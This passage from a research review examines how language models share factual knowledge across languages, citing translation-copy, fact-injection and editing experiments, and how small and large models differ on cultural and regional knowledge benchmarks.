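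Howe and Wingate tested translations as a remedy by replacing part of the text with passages that appeared twice, in two different copies. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but with two to seven copies this did little or nothing to reduce their loss on ordinary text. With two copies, more translation made the loss slightly worse. The loss did fall with eight copies, but at about 1 billion parameters it fell only when at least half of the text consisted of translation pairs, and a gap of about 0.2 remained.

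Two other methods also depended on the number of copies. Weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks parameters during training, lowered the threshold from eight copies to six when three quarters of the text was translation pairs. Rewarding the model for giving the same passage similar internal vectors in different copies closed more than 80 percent of the gap with six or eight copies and 26 percent with four. With two copies, it closed none of the gap at the standard setting and 43 percent with many more passages for comparison. Howe and Wingate have no explanation for why more copies are easier to unify. The methods worked worst with two copies, the case closest to a bilingual model.

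### What an exposure in another language is worth

To measure how far facts carry over between languages, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages, in varied wording. The researchers then asked multiple-choice questions in both languages and fitted

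accuracy = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B,

where N_A is the number of exposures in the language of the question and N_B the number in the other language. The ratio β_B/β_A gives the value of a foreign exposure as a share of a native one. They averaged it over both directions:

| Training text | 360 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | Not reported |
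| Two copies of English with separate tokens | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| English, and Arabic rewritten word by word in English tokens | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| English, and Russian rewritten word by word in English tokens | 23.3% | Not reported |

In the smaller English–Arabic model, 1,000 exposures in one language helped with questions in the other about as much as nine exposures in that other language, a ratio of 0.9 percent. The negative values are noise around zero. The ratio is approximate because the formula assumes that accuracy rises linearly with exposures, when it rises roughly with their logarithm, but no plausible correction would make the sharing substantial.

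The same model predicted English text slightly better than a model trained only on the English half of the data. Training on each language evidently helped with the other in some way, but not with these facts.

Shared meaning matters more than shared symbols. In the last two rows of the table, a dictionary replaced each Arabic or Russian word with an English one and kept the original word order. When Gaber and colleagues shuffled the Arabic dictionary, the value fell from 12.6 to 3.0 percent, and spelling Arabic in Latin letters reduced it to about zero. With two copies of English, making each token share half of its vector with its counterpart raised the value to 82.7 percent. Giving both copies identical starting vectors, which removed the extra loss for Howe and Wingate, raised it to 78.6 percent, so facts were still not fully shared.

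A model that answers in both languages after such training must have learned the fact twice. Gaber and colleagues conclude that it also used capacity to store the fact twice. That is likely, but they did not measure capacity, and seeing the fact in the second language might partly have taught the model how to retrieve a fact it had already stored.

### English with Chinese, and biographies with questions

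The artificial copies also provide a scale for judging natural text. Howe and Wingate trained models of 87 million to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia, with 767 million tokens of each. One version used an ordinary shared vocabulary, another gave each language its own, and a third trained on English alone. The shared-vocabulary version should match the English-only one if the languages share everything, and the separate-vocabulary one if they share nothing. Its English loss fell between the two, much closer to that of the separate-vocabulary version.

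The test is weak evidence about finished models. Training lasted only 5,000 steps, which left the larger models far from fully trained, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about larger sizes. English and Chinese also have few tokens in common, even in a shared vocabulary.

A second test used two forms of English text, biographies and questions with answers, about the same 15,000 invented people. A model with 35 million parameters trained only on the biographies recalled 83.8 percent of the facts in them. When the model was trained on both forms, recall from biographies fell to 51.5 percent with separate vocabularies and 18.8 percent with one shared vocabulary, while recall in question form stayed near 100 percent. Howe and Wingate call the greater loss with shared tokens destructive competition.

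They attribute the drop to limited capacity, but the model cannot have reached the kind of capacity limit found in the earlier biography experiments. If each person had about 48 bits of attributes, as in *Physics of Language Models*, all 15,000 people would come to about 0.7 million bits, or 0.02 bits per parameter. Even the biography-only model, which was trained on each fact 5,780 times, missed a sixth of them. The result is better evidence that two forms of one fact can interfere with each other during training than that storing both used up the model's capacity.

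### Facts known in only one language

Released models often give the right answer in one language and the wrong one in another. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) tested four models of 7 billion parameters on about 35,000 facts in 13 languages. On average, the models knew 42.5 percent of the facts in at least one language, 27.6 percent in their best language and 11.8 percent in the average language. If the models shared every fact across languages, their score in their best language would therefore rise by about 54 percent, not by the 150 percent in the paper's abstract. Even 54 percent is an overestimate, because a fact counted as known if any of three wordings worked, so a model had 39 chances across the 13 languages to get each fact right.

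Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked models which country various people, cities and landmarks belong to. Llama-3-70B was wrong 2.4 percent of the time in the language associated with the right country and 9.9 percent in other languages. The gap was much wider for Llama-3-8B, which was wrong 4.6 and 25.8 percent of the time. But a model that guesses the country from the language of the question, for example by answering "Saudi Arabia" when asked in Arabic, will look as if it knows more in the associated language.

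Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *ECLeKTic* by writing 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, then translating the questions into the other 11. Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Pro answered correctly in the original language, it also answered 65 percent correctly in the others. For Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the share was 23.5 percent. Across seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, this share rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters and then by only about 7 percentage points over a further fivefold increase in size, while the total number of facts recalled kept growing. Small models therefore know fewer facts and also carry a smaller share of them from one language to another.

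These gaps between languages don't show that a model stores facts more than once. If a model answers a question correctly in German but not in Hindi, the fact is in its weights, but the model fails to retrieve it when asked in Hindi. It stores such a fact once, but only people who ask in German can use it. A model can have duplicates only of facts it knows in several languages, and its answers about those facts look the same whether it has one copy or several.

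Other evidence suggests that many of the gaps arise because a model has stored a fact but fails to retrieve it in another language. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language a fact came from, the share of facts it carried over to other languages rose from 62.3 to 70.0 percent. Adding the title of the source article raised it to 75.8 percent. According to *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), exploring a question through other languages improved factual recall in every model tested. Something similar happens with skills. In *Skill Issue* (2026), Cheng, Gaber and colleagues had models of about 4 billion parameters play Nim, a game with a known winning strategy. Two of the three models mentioned the strategy much less often in Arabic and Hebrew, and most of the remaining mentions came from games in which the model had switched to Latin script partway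 through its reasoning.

### Editing a fact in one language

Ifergan and colleagues looked for duplicate copies of a fact by editing a model's weights to change the fact in one language, then checking whether the answer changed in others. For example, an edit would make the model give a false birthplace for a person when asked in English. If the model uses one stored fact for all languages, it should then give the false birthplace in the others too.

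Edits spread mostly between languages with the same script. In Mistral 7B, an edit carried over to another language with the same script 37.6 percent of the time on average. Between languages with different scripts, edits carried over only 8.4 percent of the time on average, even in BLOOM, the most multilingual of the four models. Yet BLOOM correctly recalled 36 percent of the facts it knew in one of these languages when asked in the other. For many of the facts it knows in two scripts, BLOOM therefore seems to get from name to answer separately in each script, as expected if the facts are stored twice.

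The evidence is less direct than it looks, because Hase and colleagues found that an edit can override a fact without changing the place that stores it. Even if languages share a stored fact, an edit tied to the English form of a name could leave that fact intact, and a question in Russian would still retrieve it. Three editing methods gave similar results, so a quirk of one method is unlikely to explain them, but this problem remains.

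### Shared middle layers and a late switch of language

Studies of models' internal processing seem at first to contradict the idea that a fact is stored separately for each language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) examined LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters and BLOOM with 560 million, converting the model's internal vector at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. From about layer 12 of LLaMA2, the right answer rose in the ranking both in the question's language and in English. After layer 28, the English word fell while the word in the question's language kept rising. The vectors for the same question in two languages were also most alike in the middle layers, with a similarity of about 0.8.

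When a model answered a question correctly in English but wrongly in another language, its middle layers often had the right answer. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 ranked "Ottawa" highly in its middle layers but then produced the Chinese word for Toronto. To avoid such errors, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a simple linear formula, fitted to questions that the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 percent in LLaMA2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 percent in BLOOM, which removed about one error in six in each model. These errors are failures of access, because the model had already retrieved the fact from its weights before losing it.

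Languages can share a representation of a fact in the middle layers without sharing its storage. Geva and colleagues found that earlier layers add a subject's attributes to its vector before the answer appears there. Those earlier layers could hold one link from Canada's English name to Ottawa and another from its Chinese name, both producing the same vector. Part of the similarity between languages is also unrelated to the particular fact. Until about layer 12 of LLaMA2, the vectors for "the capital of Canada" in one language and "the capital of Spain" in another were almost as similar as those for the same fact in two languages.

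### How often each language states a fact

If a model shared most of what it learned across languages, the number of times a fact appears in Catalan should matter little once the model has learned it in English. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OLMo-7B, a mainly English model whose training text and intermediate versions are public. The researchers queried the model for 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many points in training, up to 1.7 trillion tokens, and counted the documents that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer.

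The chance of recalling a fact rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of documents containing it. The correlation was 0.93 across all languages, and the trend also held within individual languages. The model nearly always recalled Russian facts that appeared in more than 1,000 documents. English accuracy reached about 80 percent after about 209 billion tokens and then barely improved, while many other languages stayed far behind, so knowing a fact in English was not enough to bring the other languages level.

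Liu and colleagues also found exceptions. For each language, they chose the document count that best separated recalled facts from missed ones, but in Arabic the model still got 209 facts right that were below that count. They attribute most such cases to transfer from English. As evidence, they report that the model's internal vectors for the Arabic and English versions of a question were more similar for these facts than for rare facts the model missed. But many of the exceptions concern continents or religions, where few answers are possible and a guess is often right.

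To separate transfer from direct learning, Oji and colleagues trained a model without the Persian sentences about the subjects they tested. In Persian, the model got 39.9 percent of the facts it knew in English right, compared with 24.4 percent of those it did not know in English. Guessing would give 20 percent. The 15-point difference is some evidence of transfer, but the amount of transfer depends on how common the subject is. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text, accuracy was about what it would be for a model never trained on Persian. For those with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions, it was 46 to 51 percent. A model of this size therefore has to learn facts about rare subjects from Persian text to answer in Persian.

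## How small models do on cultural and regional knowledge

Many facts that appear mainly in one language are about the place where people speak it, such as what children there eat as a snack or which saint a town celebrates. Large models miss many of these facts, and small models miss more. Tests of this knowledge therefore help show whether a model lacks facts because it has too few parameters or because its training text never stated them.

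### What the tests count as cultural knowledge

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) put 500 everyday questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work to people in 16 countries and regions. One asks for a common snack for preschool children. People rarely write such things down because everyone around them knows them. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 languages. They found direct English evidence for the answers to only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. Most of this knowledge is therefore long-tail. Few texts state it, often in a single language, and nobody can derive it from general principles.

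Unlike a founding year, a custom can have several right answers. Five people answered each question in the study by Myung and colleagues. On average, 3.2 of them agreed on the most common answer, and a model got credit for any answer that one of the five had given. Storing one of several accepted answers takes fewer bits than storing an exact year.

A model can store the fact that people in a country usually take off their shoes indoors, but how far a grown child should defer to a parent is a judgment. Some tests of cultural values and manners mix facts with judgments, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is missing facts.

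### Size helps least with the most local facts

The largest recent test is *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, professional and licensing exams. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions by the knowledge they require. Widely documented facts, such as those about major wars and famous people, appear in English reference works, while local facts, such as those about traditional instruments and minor historical figures, appear mainly in local-language or specialist sources. The labels are the model's judgments, not counts of documents, and they matched human annotators' labels about four times in five.

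The table shows accuracy when the models answered in the original languages.

| Family | Sizes compared | Widely documented facts | Local facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 and 27 billion | 50.5% → 68.5% | 36.1% → 46.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 billion | 38.4% → 65.4% | 29.5% → 45.3% |
| Aya Expanse | 8 and 32 billion | 42.8% → 57.2% | 35.2% → 38.7% |
| Qwen3 | 8 and 32 billion | 61.6% → 62.7% | 38.8% → 43.1% |
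| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 43.6% → 45.1% | 32.5% → 32.2% |

In every family except Qwen3, the larger model's lead over the smaller one was bigger on widely documented facts than on local ones. A frequency cutoff would produce this pattern if most local facts were too rare for either model to store. Some of the lead also comes from better command of the languages. When the questions were translated into English, the larger Llama model's lead fell from 27.0 to 15.4 points on widely documented facts and from 15.8 to 10.2 on local facts, though it was still bigger on the widely documented ones.

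Guessing makes the small models look better than they are, especially on local facts. With four options, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores

k + (1 − k)/4.

By this formula, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6 percent on local facts and the 70B model 27 percent, a 4.5-fold difference. On widely documented facts they scored 18 and 54 percent, a threefold difference. The relative gap was also wider for local facts in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, but narrower in Aya Expanse. Small models usually trail by more percentage points on widely documented facts, though the relative gap is often larger on local ones.

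*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how the gap changes as models grow, using multiple-choice questions in French about France's 13 European regions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from documents the researchers had chosen, and 3,132 were kept after checks by people and a second model. One question is which industry was unusually common among mid-sized firms around Oyonnax in 2011 (plastics). The researchers ran 32 open models of 1 to 30 billion parameters and graded each question's difficulty by how many of them got it right. Luciole is a family of open French models, and GLM-5.3 is a leading model that was not used in the grading.

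| Difficulty | Luciole 1B | Luciole 23B | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Medium | 38.1% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Hard | 19.1% | 37.2% | 68.5% |

The two Luciole models differ most on the medium questions, by 50 points, and Luciole 23B and GLM-5.3 differ most on the hard ones, by 31 points. The gap seems to be widest for facts just too rare for the smaller model in a pair to know. The Luciole models helped to define the difficulty grades, so their low scores on hard questions are partly a result of the grading, but this doesn't apply to GLM-5.3.

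Differences between regions follow the same pattern. Luciole 1B scored 46 percent on the Paris region and 47 percent on Centre-Val de Loire, one of the regions the models knew least about. Luciole 23B scored 81 and 65 percent, a lead of 36 points on the Paris region and 18 on Centre-Val de Loire. The 18-point lead could be off by several points because there were only 137 questions on that region, but Llama models show a similar contrast, with the 8-billion-parameter model leading the 1-billion-parameter one by 24 points on the Paris region and 10 on Centre-Val de Loire.

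### Too few parameters or too little text

A larger model should be more likely to keep a fact that only a few training documents state, but extra parameters cannot help it learn a fact that none of them state. Models in one family usually train on much the same text. The larger Llama 3.1 model scored 16 points higher on local facts than the 8B model, which suggests that many of those facts were in the training text and the 8B model failed to store or recall them. Apertus gained nothing from almost nine times the parameters, which suggests a shortage of text or some other weakness in training.

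Differences in training text between developers matter a great deal. Gemma 3 12B scored 43.3 percent on local facts and Qwen3 32B scored 43.1 percent, so differences in training made up for a more than twofold difference in size. Gemma 4 31B scored 57.0 percent, 10 points more than the slightly smaller Gemma 3 27B. Better training text may explain part of that rise, but Romanou and colleagues let Gemma 4 reason before answering, which also helps models recall facts.

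They also looked for facts that no model seemed to have. On 13.6 percent of the regional questions, their 23 models did no better than chance in either the original language or English. The share was 34 percent for Ghana and 30 percent for Nigeria, which suggests that the training text lacks these facts. But a question could fall into this group even if all four leading commercial models got it right and the other 19 failed, because 4 out of 23 is below the 25 percent expected from guessing. For about half of the Ghanaian questions in the group, the models did significantly worse than chance. Models that lack a fact should do about as well as chance, so those questions may have tempting wrong options or errors in the answer key. The exams also differ from country to country, and Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing countries by their scores.

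Scores by country can reflect language skill as much as knowledge. Myung and colleagues tested 16 models, which averaged 79 percent on English questions about the United States, 51 percent on Persian questions about Iran and 12 percent on Amharic questions about Ethiopia. A model that reads Amharic poorly would do badly on those last questions even if it had stored the answers.

*Global PIQA* (2025) comes closer to separating weak language skills from missing local knowledge. More than 350 researchers wrote 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, and about 60 percent of these questions have some local element. They also translated a second set of culturally neutral questions into 131 varieties. In Lingala, the best model scored 92 percent on the neutral set and 72 percent on the local one. The neutral questions have four options and the local ones two. After correcting for guessing,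 the model knew an estimated 89 percent of the neutral answers and 44 percent of the local ones. Weak Lingala cannot explain that drop, although the two sets may differ in difficulty.

The same benchmark provides some evidence against the capacity explanation. Open models' accuracy on the local questions rose with size but began to level off at 30 to 40 billion parameters. Some closed models scored above 90 percent, so the test's ceiling did not cause the leveling off. But it may be weak evidence about stored facts, because the two-option format leaves a narrow range of scores and a model can often answer from context without knowing the dish or festival in the question.

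These comparisons don't control how often each local fact appears in training, so they cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from model size and how much from the training text. The experiment that removed Persian sentences about particular subjects controlled that frequency, but at only one model size. Training models of several sizes on text that includes each local fact a known number of times would separate the two effects.

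### Small models built for one language or region

Training a small model mostly on one region's language should help if the model has seen too little text from that region, but should help less if it has no room to store more facts. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) notes that few strong open models have been adapted to a single language other than English, so there is little evidence on this.

The best examples are in French. CroissantLLM, a French-English model with about 1.3 billion parameters, correctly answered 11 of the 84 short-answer French questions used by Chen and colleagues. Two larger general models did worse, with Qwen3 1.7B answering 3 and Qwen3.5 2B answering 5. Mistral 7B, a general model from a French company, answered 19. Chen and colleagues present these results as a trend, not a controlled experiment, and a lead of six or eight questions could be partly due to luck.

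French models had mixed results on the larger French test. Luciole 8B scored 70.1 percent, between Llama 3.1 8B (67.5) and Qwen3.5 9B (71.9). It nearly matched GLM-4.7-Flash (70.6), a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total parameters, and beat it by 2 points when the prompt included three solved examples. At the smallest size, Luciole 1B scored 42.4 percent, below Llama 3.2 1B (44.3). Lucie 7B, another French model, scored 54.5 percent, 5 points below a Mistral model of similar size.

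Luciole 23B scored highest of the 32 open models, at 75.6 percent, but it was also the largest dense one. Across all the models, accuracy rose by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a 23-billion-parameter model should outscore a 12-billion-parameter one by about 8 points. Luciole outscored the best 12-billion-parameter models by about 5 points, so its size is enough to explain its lead.

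French models also had no consistent advantage on 220 questions about regional words and expressions. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues suggest that regional French is as scarce in the text collected for French models as it is in multilingual text. If so, building a model for French as a whole would not correct the shortage, and a developer would need text from the regions themselves.

The effect of training text is clearer in larger models built for one region. Myung and colleagues found that Qwen1.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best on questions about China. HyperCLOVA X, from the South Korean company Naver, beat GPT-4 on questions about North Korea, although GPT-4 was the strongest model overall.

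Small models can also rank first by chance. Gemma 3 4B scored highest of all the models that Romanou and colleagues tested in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, ahead of the model that did best overall. It scored 27 percent on questions where guessing gives 25 percent.

### What multiple choice hides

Most of these results come from multiple-choice tests, which can understate the gap between small and large models, as they did with medical questions. Suppose a small model knows 10 percent of a set of local facts and a large one knows 40 percent. Their scores would be 30 points apart on open questions. On questions with four options, if both guessed blindly when they didn't know the answer, they would score 32.5 and 55 percent, a gap of 22.5 points. If both could rule out two wrong options before guessing, they would score 55 and 70 percent. The large model's score would then be only about a quarter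 higher, although it knows four times as many of the facts.

Some questions also let a model infer a local fact from a better-known one. One question, rated hard in the French test, asks which territory annexed in 1768 kept using Italian in notarial records until the mid-nineteenth century. A model that knows when France acquired Corsica can answer it without knowing what language Corsican notaries used.

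The multiple-choice format can also make a model seem to know less than it does. CroissantLLM's chat version scored 20.8 percent on the French test, no better than chance, and mostly picked option C. The base version had answered some harder questions in its own words, so the chat version probably had trouble with the format as well as the facts. The base version of Gemma 4 E2B improved from 44 to 58 percent when the prompt included three solved examples, which showed it how to answer but gave it few of the facts it needed. Small models' scores on such tests can therefore be too high because of guessing or too low because of formatting, and only guessing consistently makes them look closer to large models.

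Open-ended answers reveal failures that multiple-choice questions hide. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) had people rate models' answers about the Igbo of Nigeria and also gave the models multiple-choice questions. They found that fluent language did not indicate cultural knowledge, and that models could answer multiple-choice questions by matching patterns without understanding the culture. *TALES* (2025), a study of stories that models wrote about India, reports that the models answered 77 percent of standalone cultural questions correctly in English but misrepresented the same kind of knowledge in their stories.
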